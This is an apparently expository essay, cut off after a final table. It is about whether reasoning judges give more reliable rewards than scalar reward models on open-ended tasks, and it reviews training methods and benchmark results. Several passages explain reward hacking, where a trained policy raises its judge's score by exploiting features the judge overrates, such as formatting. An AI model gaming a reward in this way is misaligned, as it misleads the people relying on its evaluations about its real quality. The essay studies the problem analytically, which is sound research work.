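# Reasoning judges as a source of reward on open-ended tasks: better judgment or relocated errors?

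## What is a reasoning judge, and what would count as a more reliable reward?

A reasoning judge is a language model that reasons in writing about the merits of another model's answer before scoring it or picking the better of two answers. AI developers use such judges to compare finished models. They also use them in training, where the judge's verdict becomes the reward, the number that determines which of a model's answers the next round of training will make more likely. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed "reasoning reward models" as a separate class, hypothesizing that a judge will judge better if it thinks at length before its verdict.

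Because of how rewards work, that hypothesis is easiest to test in mathematics and hardest to test in writing, advice and general helpfulness, where it would be most useful.

### How a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or another model scores them. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. The cycle repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

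The score comes with no explanation of what was good or bad, so the policy learns only from differences between scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, takes the scores of a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 7, 5, 5 and 3 become roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing. If all four had scored 5, the policy would have learned nothing from that prompt.

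For some tasks, a short program can supply the score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of summing all primes below 20, where the program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 or 0. For code, the program runs the policy's function on inputs with known outputs, such as 55 for the tenth Fibonacci number. The program can still reject a correct answer if it doesn't recognise the formatting, which is why, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), modern systems often add symbolic simplification and rewards for correct formatting. The same textbook sensibly argues that a reward need not be perfect, but must be reliable enough that optimising it improves the real task.

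Tasks such as writing a poem or a condolence note are non-verifiable, meaning that no program or answer key can mark the response right or wrong. A program could check that a condolence note includes the dead person's name and is under 150 words, but a cold, careless note can pass both tests. A short story has no correct version to compare against, and whether career advice was good depends on the person who asked and on what happens years later. Lambert contrasts two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. Only the question about the president has a right answer. The label "non-verifiable" applies to the task as a whole, and parts of a response may still be checkable. For example, career advice can misstate a visa rule, and a story can mistakenly bring back a character who died in the second paragraph.

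### From people's choices to a single number

Developers have long asked people to judge responses to non-verifiable tasks. People cannot read every response that a policy writes during training, so they compare a limited number, and developers train a model to predict their choices. Here, a judge is any model that scores or compares responses, whether for training or evaluation.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a judge has to do. A user writes: "My presentation went terribly. I froze up in front of everyone." Response A opens with sympathy and offers three bulleted suggestions, including waiting until tomorrow to analyze what went wrong. Response B describes public speaking anxiety as a physiological response involving the amygdala, recommends more practice and mentions exposure therapy. The reference preference is A.

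The traditional judge for this is a scalar reward model. Its builders take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs one number, and train it on pairs in which people have marked a winner. The usual training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores and d = r(A) − r(B), then

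P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

and the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is −ln P for the response that people chose.

Suppose the model gives response A a score of 1.4 and response B a score of 0.4. The gap is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73 that people prefer A. If people did prefer A, the loss is 0.31. If they preferred B, the loss is 1.31, because the model gave B a probability of only 0.27. Training also corrects the gap more strongly when the model is wrong, because the correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response people rejected. Here the correction is nearly three times as strong if people preferred B (0.73 against 0.27). At a gap of 3 in the right direction, the probability is 0.95 and there is almost no correction.

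The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and notes that any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels out. A poem's score of 3 therefore can't be compared with an email's score of 2. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, go further, arguing that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. The right order is enough to pick the best of several answers, but GRPO also uses the spacing of the scores within a group, so two judges with identical rankings can still train a policy somewhat differently.

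### Judges that write

A generative reward model keeps the ordinary text output of a language model and gives its verdict as words or digits. Unlike a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, it can in principle explain why it preferred one response to another. The simplest kind writes only the verdict, such as "A" or "7". A reasoning judge is a generative reward model that writes a chain of reasoning before its verdict.

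The order of the reasons and the verdict matters because a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all those before it. Reasons can therefore change the verdict only if they come before it. The boundary between reasoning judges and other language-model judges is not sharp, since a common older prompt already asked for "a short explanation" before the verdict. Chen and colleagues reserve their term for judges that produce long, coherent chains of reasoning, and consider the reasoning of earlier generative judges often superficial.

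Judges also differ in how many responses they assess at once. A pointwise judge scores one response alone, and a pairwise judge chooses the better of two. (A scalar reward model learns from pairs but scores pointwise.) *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses pointwise judges that give whole-number scores from 0 to 9. Whole numbers produce ties, and the policy learns nothing from ties, so the paper uses the expected score. For example, a judge that puts 60% probability on 7 and 40% on 8 returns 7.4. Pairwise judging needs no absolute scale but takes more judgments. Eight responses need eight pointwise scores, or 28 comparisons if every response is compared with every other.

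In the failed presentation example, the scalar model returned only two scores, 1.4 and 0.4. A judge following the RM-R1 instructions would first classify the request as "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning task, it would solve the problem itself and then compare the responses with its own solution. This request is chat, so it would write a rubric, perhaps giving half the weight to emotional support, a third to usable advice and the rest to clarity, and justify those weights. It would then quote or summarise both responses, compare them under each heading, and finish with its verdict, "A".

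The reasoning judge reaches the same verdict as the scalar model, but it also writes a page of text that may have influenced that verdict. Lai and colleagues use the example to show that the text can be wrong even when the verdict is right. The judge picks A because a bulleted list is easier to scan than a dense paragraph. In the reference explanation, A is better because it acknowledges how the user feels, while B is clinical and insensitive.

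### Three things "reliable" can mean

People who call one judge more reliable than another may have any of three properties in mind.

The most familiar standard of reliability is label accuracy, the share of a fixed set of response pairs on which the judge's choice matches the human preference. It is easy to compute, and most leaderboards for reward models report it. But where the labels reflect individual people's taste, its useful ceiling is well below 100%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that trained labellers comparing responses to ordinary user requests agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A judge that matched one labeller's choices on 95% of such pairs would have learned that labeller's habits along with whatever it learned about quality.

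A second property is that the judge reaches its verdicts for sound reasons, which is tested by examining its rationale, the reasons it writes. Lai and colleagues measure spurious correctness, the share of label-matching verdicts whose rationale misses the reference reason. If a judge gets 75 of 100 pairs right and 30 of those 75 rest on the wrong reason, its label accuracy is 75% and its spurious correctness is 40%. It was right for the right reason on only 45 pairs. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure, rationale consistency, which is the share of human annotators' specific reasons that the judge also gives. Each of the judge's reasons can match at most one human reason, so a vague remark cannot count several times. In one case, experts comparing two sets of advertisements made four specific points: three faults in the set they rejected and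 one in the set they preferred. Two judges picked the right set, but one recovered three of the four points and scored 75%, while the other praised the emoji and the clear labels, recovered none of the points and scored 0%.

A judge's reasons matter partly because a correct verdict on a pair is weak evidence of sound reasoning, since random guessing would be right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where there are so many possible answers that invalid reasoning rarely leads to the correct one. In pairwise judging, a flawed critique often accompanies a correct label.

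Measures of this second kind also have a weakness, because they treat the reference reasons as complete. Response A in the presentation example begins "I've been there", which is false when a language model writes it. Neither rationale in the illustration mentions this. A judge that still preferred A but focused on the false claim might well fail the test, even though the flaw it noticed is real.

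The third property, and the one training needs, is that the reward stays informative while a policy learns to raise it. The pairs in a test set are fixed, but a policy changes during training, and its responses become less and less like those the judge learned from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the judge as having to extrapolate where it used to interpolate. If the judge overrates some feature, the policy will tend to produce more of it. The result, called reward hacking, is that the policy's score from its training judge rises while its real quality falls or stays the same. Measuring real quality throughout a long training run would take a great many human readers, so experimenters often use a gold-standard judge instead, a stronger model whose judgments they treat as the truth. This makes controlled experiments practical,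 but if both judges share a flaw, a policy that exploits it will appear to improve.

A judge can improve on one of these properties without improving on another, as the presentation example shows. Imagine 100 pairs of comforting replies, where the warmer reply is the one with bullet points in 80 pairs. A judge that looks only for bullet points has a label accuracy of 80%. A policy trained against it will learn to use bullet points, which raises its reward without making its replies any kinder. Suppose the developers then fix the judge so that it attends to warmth, but it misreads warmth in one pair out of five. Label accuracy on the same pairs is still 80%, even though the rationales are much better and training now at least pushes the policy towards warmth.

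Conversely, a judge may become more accurate on a test set without becoming more useful for training, if the test set is full of mistakes that the policy never makes. A scalar reward model, which writes no rationale to test, might in some settings hold up better under training than a judge that produces well-written rationales. Sound reasons plausibly make rewards more durable, but whether they do so reliably has to be tested empirically.

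### Two positions and what each predicts

The argument for reasoning judges starts with the work that Chen and colleagues say a preference requires: inferring which criteria apply, weighing them against one another, and imagining what would happen if someone acted on the response. A scalar model has to do all of this in one pass and express the result as one number, so it may rely on features that correlate with quality in its training pairs, such as length or formatting. A reasoning judge can determine that a message about a humiliating failure calls for tact before it evaluates the layout. It can also use more computation on harder cases, and its developers can read and correct its reasons. On this view, the advantage should not depend on having an answer key, because choosing and applying criteria is also reasoning.

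Someone who thinks reasoning improves judgment should expect reasoning judges to match human preferences more often on stories and advice as well as on mathematics, with the largest gains where the better response is not obvious at a glance. The reasons these judges give should become more like those careful people give. Human readers should find that policies trained against reasoning judges keep improving after policies trained against simpler judges have started to exploit those judges. Letting a judge reason for longer should also improve its judgments, at least up to a point.

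Sceptics argue that developers measure wrong verdicts and train them away because they can see them, while less visible errors survive. Wang and colleagues argue that a judge trained only on whether its verdict matches the label can learn shortcuts that produce the right label, then attach reasons that had little to do with it. Errors in those reasons survive because nothing in the training penalises them. Errors that several judges share can also survive, because judges that learned from the same stronger model, or from much the same text, will tend to confirm one another. Training a policy against a judge amounts to a long search for whatever the judge overrates, so the policy is likely to find these remaining errors. Longer reasoning can also make the verdict itself worse. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) describes cases where reasoning brings irrelevant considerations into the evaluation,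 and suggests that it helps mainly when there is something to verify.

A sceptic should therefore expect accuracy to improve mostly in mathematics, code and the checkable parts of other tasks. Labels could become more accurate while rationales get no better, or get worse. In training, reward hacking should appear later than with a scalar model or in a less familiar form, perhaps as responses that several model judges score highly but a human reader would reject. Scoring should also take more compute, since the judge writes a page of reasoning for every response.

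One example that Chen and colleagues use to showcase their judge can be read as evidence of either better judgment or relocated errors. Asked to compare two lists of the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, an early version of the judge rewarded breadth and tidy organisation but did not check whether the symptoms were correct. The finished judge gave accuracy the largest weight, 40%, and marked one list down for including items "not typical" of the disease, such as vision loss. Accuracy is a better criterion for medical information, and this shift is what optimists hope for from reasoning judges. But vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, which can damage the blood vessels of the retina. The preferred list also leaves out jaundice and swelling of the hands and feet, two common signs that the rejected list includes. The final choice may still be defensible, because the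 preferred list describes the pain for which the disease is best known. The judge's rationale reads like careful medical checking, and a developer without medical knowledge would probably have accepted it.

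## How is a judge taught to reason when no answer can be checked?

Developers train a reasoning judge by checking its verdicts against human preferences. Each entry in their dataset holds a prompt, two responses and a label l that marks the response a human annotator preferred. The judge reads the prompt and the responses, writes its reasoning and ends with a verdict, v, which counts as correct if v = l. Writing a condolence note is still a non-verifiable task, because no program can tell whether one note is better than another, but a program can easily check whether the judge picked the same note as the annotator. Developers can therefore use the same kind of reinforcement learning that made language models better at mathematics.

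During this training, the judge is the policy, and a short program scores its judgments. Chen and colleagues, who trained their RM-R1 judges this way in May 2025, define the goal as maximising the expected share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the label (v = l). The judge is therefore trained on label accuracy, which is also what the leaderboards measure.

The labels can also be made without human raters. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) constructed all 22,000 of their training pairs. For 17,000 real user requests, they had a language model distort the request and answer the distorted version, then used that answer as the worse response to the original. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. Such labels are easy to produce, but they define "better" narrowly. A judge can do well on the first kind by detecting that a response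 answers a slightly different question, which is useful but won't help it tell a moving story from a dull one. RM-R1's training set is also less open-ended than the model's general purpose would suggest. About two-thirds of its 72,000 pairs are reasoning tasks, including 8,000 code pairs from an existing dataset whose makers had planted bugs.

Preference data can also contain accidental clues to the preferred response. In one part of a public dataset, making up about 30% of it, Chen and colleagues noticed that the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that the preferred responses lacked. They removed that part because a judge could have identified every preferred response in it by looking for the marker.

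### Learning what a judgment looks like

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows some of the time. When Chen and colleagues applied it directly to an ordinary chat model, the judgments grew longer, but training became unstable and the reward fell sharply near the end. They therefore start with distillation, training a smaller model to reproduce a stronger model's outputs, here including its reasoning.

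Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a judgment of each of about 8,700 pairs. About a quarter of these judgments disagreed with the labels, mostly on the harder chat pairs. For each of those, OpenAI's o3 received the prompt, the failed judgment and the correct label, and wrote a new judgment that arrived at the label.

This kind of repair is fairly safe in mathematics, because anyone can check the new derivation. For a chat pair, o3 was given the winning response and had to supply reasons. Those reasons may not have been the annotators', and o3 might not have reached the same verdict without the label. Some of Claude's "errors" may also have been reasonable disagreements. The smaller model was still trained on roughly 2,000 of these judgments as if they were examples of careful deliberation.

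*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-GRM, a judge from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. For some of the warm-up data, the researchers named the preferred response in the prompt. The resulting critiques sometimes took shortcuts to the known answer, especially on reasoning tasks. The judgments written without the hint also seemed more valuable, since leaving them out of the warm-up lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points, while leaving out the hinted ones lowered it by 0.8.

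Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, avoid hints. They had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, judge each pair ten times without seeing the human label. They then discarded the judgments that disagreed with the label and kept the longest of the rest. They dropped pairs where all ten disagreed, which left 6,000 of about 10,000. In these examples, the reasoning at least came before a verdict that the model reached by itself. But the judge never trains on the pairs that QwQ got wrong all ten times, and on open-ended tasks it may have the most to learn from those.

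Think-RM's judgments are also less structured than RM-R1's. RM-R1 starts by writing a rubric or solving the problem, whereas Think-RM produces a long train of thought in which it often reconsiders earlier points. In one example, the judge compares two recipes for tahu gejrot, an Indonesian tofu dish. It first leans towards recipe B because recipe A is cut off before the end. It then starts to favour A because B uses ordinary soy sauce, while the dish typically calls for kecap manis, a sweet soy sauce. This reconsideration is impressive, but it depends on a checkable fact, even though the task is open-ended.

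Hong and colleagues got better results on every benchmark they tried when they chose the longest judgments for the warm-up rather than the shortest. Reinforcement learning then removed much of the padding. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice small errors in well-presented answers, the average judgment shrank from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800, while accuracy stayed at 75%.

A stronger teacher may not be necessary. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge that can run Python code. One version had no teacher and alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation of its own successful judgments. At 4 billion parameters, it scored 1.2% higher than the version that started with distillation. However, a judge can correct itself by running code, which it can't do when it compares two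 poems. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, kept an initial training stage before reinforcement learning but used only a small amount of curated data for it.

### A reward for the verdict alone

After the warm-up, RM-R1 trains on about 64,000 more pairs and writes seven judgments of each. The reward for a judgment is

R = +1 if v = l, and −1 otherwise.

The program that computes R reads only the verdict, which the judge puts between two tags at the end of its output. A separate penalty discourages the judge from drifting far from the model it was before reinforcement learning.

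In the earlier example of the failed presentation, the label is A. If four of the seven judgments choose A and three choose B, the average reward is 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.99. GRPO then gives each of the four a training signal of +0.87 and each of the three −1.15. The same signal applies to every token in a judgment.

One of the four judgments might favor A because it acknowledges the user's distress, and another because bullet points are easy to scan. The third might praise a suggestion that A doesn't contain. The fourth might argue for B throughout and then end with "A". All four receive +0.87, so training makes all of their reasoning more likely. A judgment that favors B because a language model can't truthfully say "I've been there" receives −1.15, so training makes that accurate observation less likely, along with the rest of the text.

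The reward does supervise the reasoning indirectly. Over thousands of pairs, training will favor reasons that reliably lead to the right verdict over reasons that do so by luck. In mathematics, this strongly favors good reasoning, because working out the correct answer is by far the best way to predict which response is correct. In chat, several kinds of reason may predict the label about equally well, and the reward cannot distinguish between them. The reward also doesn't improve reasons that accompany a verdict without influencing it. These will probably stay much as the warm-up left them, so the quality of the teacher's reasons matters more for chat than for mathematics.

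RM-R1, Think-RM, DeepSeek-GRM and J1 reward only the verdict or the scores, though other developers also reward the rationale. RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM use rewards of +1 and −1, while Think-RM and J1 use 1 and 0. This difference should hardly matter, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. With rewards of 1 and 0, the seven judgments above would still receive +0.87 and −1.15.

When Whitehouse and colleagues penalised wrong verdicts, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on one benchmark and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on another. If they used the standard normalisation, these changes are probably mostly noise between training runs. The two benchmarks have only 205 and 350 pairs, so a gain of a few points on either is weak evidence of improvement.

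Some variants require more than one correct choice between two responses. One version of Think-RM predicts how strongly people preferred one response over the other, on a scale from −3 to 3, and earns half the reward if it gets only the direction right. In one variant of J1, the judge sees each pair in both orders and earns a reward only if it is right both times. A judge that always chose the first response would earn the ordinary reward half the time but never this one, while a judge that guessed at random would earn this one a quarter of the time. With this reward, the smaller J1 judge reversed its verdict on 29% of pairs when the responses were swapped, down from 37%.

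Xu and colleagues go furthest in checking what happens before the verdict. Their judge earns the full reward only if its verdict is correct, its output follows the required format and any code it runs is free of errors. A correct verdict that fails one of the other checks earns a tenth of that reward. On helpfulness and safety prompts, the judge earns the full reward only if it also runs no code. This is sensible, as these prompts usually involve little to compute, but it means that the judge's reasons again go unchecked on open-ended tasks.

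### From verdicts to scores

RM-R1 and Think-RM compare two responses at a time, while GRPO needs a score for every response in a group. J1 and DeepSeek-GRM can produce scores, even though they learn mostly from preferences. The pointwise version of J1 gives each response a separate score from 0 to 10 and is rewarded if the preferred response gets the higher score.

DeepSeek-GRM reads all the responses together. It first writes "principles", which are criteria for judging responses to this prompt, then critiques the responses and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Its reward is +1 only if the response labeled best scores strictly higher than all the others.

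In a small experiment, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek asked GPT-4o to write its own principles before judging difficult chat pairs. Its accuracy barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. When they kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, accuracy rose to 77.8%. For Gemma-2-27B, a weaker model, it rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. Some of this gain may come from leaked answers, because the filter used the test pairs' labels. Still, the experiment gave them a reason to train a model to write principles and judge together. In the finished judge, removing the principles lowered average accuracy from 69.9% to 67.5%.

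The other addition is voting. DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same responses up to 32 times, writing new principles and shuffling the responses each time, and add up the scores. This raised its average from 69.9% to 71.0%. Liu and colleagues then trained a second model to predict which judgments were correct and counted only the half it rated highest, which raised the average to 72.8%. This second model is a scalar reward model, so it rates the written judgments without giving reasons. It too learned only from whether the scores matched the labels.

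### How much accuracy the training added

All four papers report a gain, but against different baselines. RM-R1's headline claim is that it outperforms much larger models by up to 4.9%, which matches the relative gap between its best judge, averaging 81.5% on three benchmarks, and GPT-4o, averaging 77.7%. The best scalar reward model in the comparison, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averages 78.8%. RM-R1's lead over it comes entirely from RM-Bench, where RM-R1 scores 83.9% against 70.9%. The scalar model scores higher on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness in everyday scenarios.

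Think-RM reports an 8% improvement on RM-Bench as its main result. Its tables show a score of 75.1%, against 68.3% for a scalar model trained from the same starting model on the same data. J1's 70-billion-parameter judge scores 69.6% on PPE, a large benchmark with one part based on human preferences and another on tasks with correct answers. EvalPlanner, an earlier reasoning judge trained on the same pairs with an older method, scored 67.9%. The 2026 conference version of J1 adds a 32-billion-parameter judge that outperforms OpenAI's o3 and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks. DeepSeek-GRM averages 69.9% on four benchmarks before voting, against 68.6% for a scalar model with the same starting model and compatible training data.

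The gains look different when divided between open-ended and checkable tasks. The table gives them in percentage points.

| Judge | Baseline and benchmark | Open-ended tasks | Checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B | INF-ORM scalar model, 70B; RM-Bench | chat +7.9 | mathematics +26.2, code +17.3 |
| Think-RM, 8B | scalar model, same data; RM-Bench | chat +5.3 | mathematics +12.8, code +0.8 |
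| Think-RM, 8B | scalar model, same data; HelpSteer3 | general requests 0.0 | code +7.4 |
| J1, 70B | its own starting model; PPE | human preferences +0.4 | correctness +7.2 |
| J1, 8B | its own starting model; PPE | human preferences +3.9 | correctness +4.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, one judgment | scalar model, same starting model; PPE | human preferences −3.6 | correctness −6.9 |

The comparison in the first row is the least controlled, because the two models differ in size, starting point and training data. RM-Bench has only 129 chat prompts, so its chat figures are less certain than the rest. PPE's human preferences come from a public chatbot site where people ask all sorts of questions, so they are at best a rough measure of open-ended judgment.

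Even so, the results in the table mostly support the sceptics. The largest gains are in mathematics, and two of the better-controlled comparisons on human preferences show almost no gain. A further experiment with DeepSeek-GRM suggests why. When Liu and colleagues gave it the correct answers to PPE's checkable tasks, its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6%, so its main difficulty was finding the answer rather than comparing responses with it. More reasoning can help a judge find the answer to a mathematics problem, but a task such as writing a condolence note has no correct answer to find.

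J1's measured gains also depend heavily on the choice of open-ended test. The 70-billion-parameter judge gained only 0.4 points on human preferences, but 12.7 points on RewardBench's hard chat pairs. Many of those pairs include a response to a subtly different instruction, much like the pairs Whitehouse and colleagues constructed for training. The judge seems to have become much better at the kind of comparison it was trained on, but little better at predicting people's preferences more generally.

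Other results are more favorable to the view that reasoning improves judgment. Chen and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same data, once to output only the verdict and once to reason first. Reasoning raised the average from 77.4% to 81.2%. The largest improvement, from 65.9% to 73.0%, was on RMB, which is not mainly a test of mathematics. On RewardBench, their full training raised accuracy by 8.8 points on hard chat pairs and 8.9 points on reasoning pairs. Most of the overall improvement on that benchmark came from reinforcement learning alone, before they added rubrics or distillation.

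Practice on checkable tasks can also carry over to open-ended ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the mathematics pairs from DeepSeek-GRM's training data, its accuracy fell by 7.9 points on hard chat pairs but only 1.3 points on reasoning pairs.

DeepSeek-GRM's advantage over its scalar counterpart doesn't clearly support either side. When comparing pairs of responses on RMB, DeepSeek-GRM is slightly worse on helpfulness (80.5% against 83.0%) but far better on harmlessness (76.1% against 51.0%). Deciding whether a response is harmful often involves applying a rule to a case, so writing out the rule may help even though the task isn't mathematical.

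### What the laboratories say about using these judges

Most of these judges come wholly or partly from industry. Whitehouse and colleagues, who created J1, work at Meta, Xu and colleagues developed their judge at Google, and Hong's co-authors include researchers at Amazon. Their papers describe research models, and a judge's accuracy on a benchmark does not show that a laboratory uses it to train products. Whitehouse and colleagues present J1 as a general judge for different stages of model development, including evaluation and training.

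DeepSeek's researchers were more cautious in April 2025. They wrote that generative judges are much less efficient than scalar models of the same size, which hinders their large-scale use in reinforcement learning. They left integrating DeepSeek-GRM into such training for future work, and suggested that it could write and store its principles for each prompt in advance. They also proposed using the judge's written reasons to give developers a readable list of a model's weaknesses, by collecting the principles on which its responses lose to another model's.

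## Are the gains in accuracy confined to tasks with checkable answers?

RM-R1's lead over the best scalar model was larger in mathematics than in chat, but other differences between the two judges could explain that. A better test uses one model and changes only whether it reasons at length before its verdict.

Several recent hybrid models allow this comparison because they have a setting that makes the same weights either reason first or answer almost at once. The model has the same knowledge in both modes and has seen the same test pairs, if any, in training, so any consistent difference in accuracy should come from the reasoning. The next best comparison is between a matched pair, two models that a developer trained separately from the same starting point, one to reason and one to answer directly. Their difference in accuracy may come as much from the extra training as from the reasoning.

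In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, the prompt for the non-reasoning mode still asks for a "short explanation" before the verdict, so switching modes measures what long deliberation adds to a few sentences of reasoning, not to none. The models also learned to reason mainly by solving problems with checkable answers, and had no special training as judges. If reasoning helps them most in mathematics, that may partly reflect that training.

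### The same model with and without long reasoning

*Reasoning Is Not Free* tested three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open family of hybrid models, on three benchmarks. Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion model, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion model. The gap was larger for a matched pair built on Llama 3.1 (67.3% without reasoning and 79.9% with it), but the reasoning model had also been trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

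The gains were concentrated in mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge they were small, and in places reasoning lowered accuracy.

The knowledge result counts against the simple claim that reasoning helps wherever there is an answer to check, because all the knowledge pairs have an answer key. They make up half of JudgeBench, one of the three benchmarks, and come from college-level multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry.

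Two of the paper's examples suggest when reasoning helps a judge. In the first, a pair of responses answers a question about how many factors of 7 are in the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Without long reasoning, the judge preferred the more detailed response, which had overlooked that 49 contains two 7s. With reasoning, it calculated the answer itself (seven multiples of 7, plus one extra factor from 49, makes eight) and chose the correct response. The second pair answers a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The reasoning judge concluded that the answer had to be the option with a 128 Hz tuning fork, and rejected the response that the answer key marks as correct. The non-reasoning judge picked the correct response, though largely because it was more detailed and settled on a single answer.

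The useful distinction may be between answers that a judge can work out from the question alone and answers that require prior knowledge. The factors of 7 are the first kind. The medical question is the second, and if the judge lacks the knowledge, reasoning for longer may only produce a more elaborate argument for the wrong option.

### How much of the gain comes from chat?

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reach a much more enthusiastic conclusion from similar evidence in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They also switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models and tested them on RewardBench, showing each pair of responses in both orders. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without reasoning and then with it.

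| Qwen3 model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning (mathematics and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

The headline figure is the 4-billion-parameter model's average gain of 10.5 points over the four categories. Mathematics and code account for about 45% of it, Chat Hard for 44%, safety for 8% and ordinary chat for 2%. RewardBench has 358 ordinary chat pairs, so the chat gain is seven more correct judgments out of 716.

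That gain is so small partly because the 4-billion-parameter model was already right 95% of the time. The smallest model had far more room to improve, and reasoning raised its chat accuracy by 19 points, as much as in mathematics and code. This is the study's best evidence that reasoning can help with ordinary conversation. However, most of these pairs set a good response against a clearly weaker one. The result shows that reasoning can help a very weak judge recognize obvious differences, but it is little evidence that reasoning helps with close calls.

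The changes in individual verdicts are more informative than the averages. In mathematics and code, reasoning corrected the 4-billion-parameter model's verdict on 16.6% of items and made a correct verdict wrong on 1.7%, a ratio of almost ten to one. In Chat Hard the ratio was nearly six to one (22.5% against 4.0%). In ordinary chat it was only three to two (2.7% against 1.8%), close to what we would expect if the model had judged the same pairs twice with some randomness. The judge's consistency when the two responses swapped places followed the same pattern, rising from 76% to 96% in mathematics and code but staying at 95.25% in ordinary chat.

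So the case for a gain beyond mathematics and code rests mostly on Chat Hard. Jayarao and colleagues describe its comparisons as subtle and often ambiguous, and conclude that reasoning is especially valuable when there is no clear reference answer. But many of these pairs, like J1's training pairs, include a response to a slightly different request. In one rubric, the researchers tell the judge to check that a response "solves the stated task, not a similar neighbor", and in another they warn about answers that are eloquent but wrong. No program could mark these responses, but a careful reader usually could, by comparing each one with the request.

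The apparent disagreement between the two papers also comes partly from how they divide the data. *Reasoning Is Not Free* combines Chat and Chat Hard into a single chat category. Combining them in the 4-billion-parameter model's results above gives a chat gain of about 11 points, nearly all of it from Chat Hard.

Jayarao and colleagues also gave the non-reasoning judge a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 9 points in mathematics and code and 10 in Chat Hard, but did not raise it in ordinary chat. Reasoning and a reference answer therefore help on the same kinds of task, which fits the earlier finding that DeepSeek-GRM's main difficulty was working out the answer.

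On safety, by contrast, a written rubric raised the same model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning raised it only to 87.7%. Whether an assistant should refuse a borderline request depends on rules that somebody has chosen, and a judge can't deduce those rules by reasoning longer. The same may be true of much open-ended judgment. For example, a judge of condolence notes might gain more from one sentence about what bereaved people tend to find hurtful than from another thousand tokens of reasoning, although neither paper tested anything like this.

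The pattern also held in other languages. On a sample of a multilingual version of RewardBench covering 23 languages, reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 20 points in mathematics and code and by 11 points in Chat Hard, while accuracy in ordinary chat fell by 0.1 points.

### Larger models and human preferences

Small open models may be too weak to use their reasoning on subtle questions. Lai and colleagues also tested much larger commercial models on RewardBench 2 and on two benchmarks with human labels (HelpSteer3 and the human-preference part of PPE). For the four thinking and non-thinking pairs in their results, the table gives label accuracy in percent without and with thinking, and the change in percentage points.

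| Pair | Type of comparison | HelpSteer3 | PPE, human preferences | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | mode switch | 75.9 → 77.5 (+1.6) | 66.4 → 66.8 (+0.4) | 90.2 → 91.9 (+1.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | mode switch | 78.4 → 79.9 (+1.5) | 69.2 → 68.7 (−0.5) | 91.6 → 93.1 (+1.5) |
| GPT-5 | separate models | 77.5 → 76.0 (−1.5) | 66.6 → 64.7 (−1.9) | 93.4 → 92.6 (−0.8) |
| Qwen3-4B | separate models | 72.8 → 72.5 (−0.3) | 60.4 → 61.5 (+1.1) | 85.3 → 87.8 (+2.5) |

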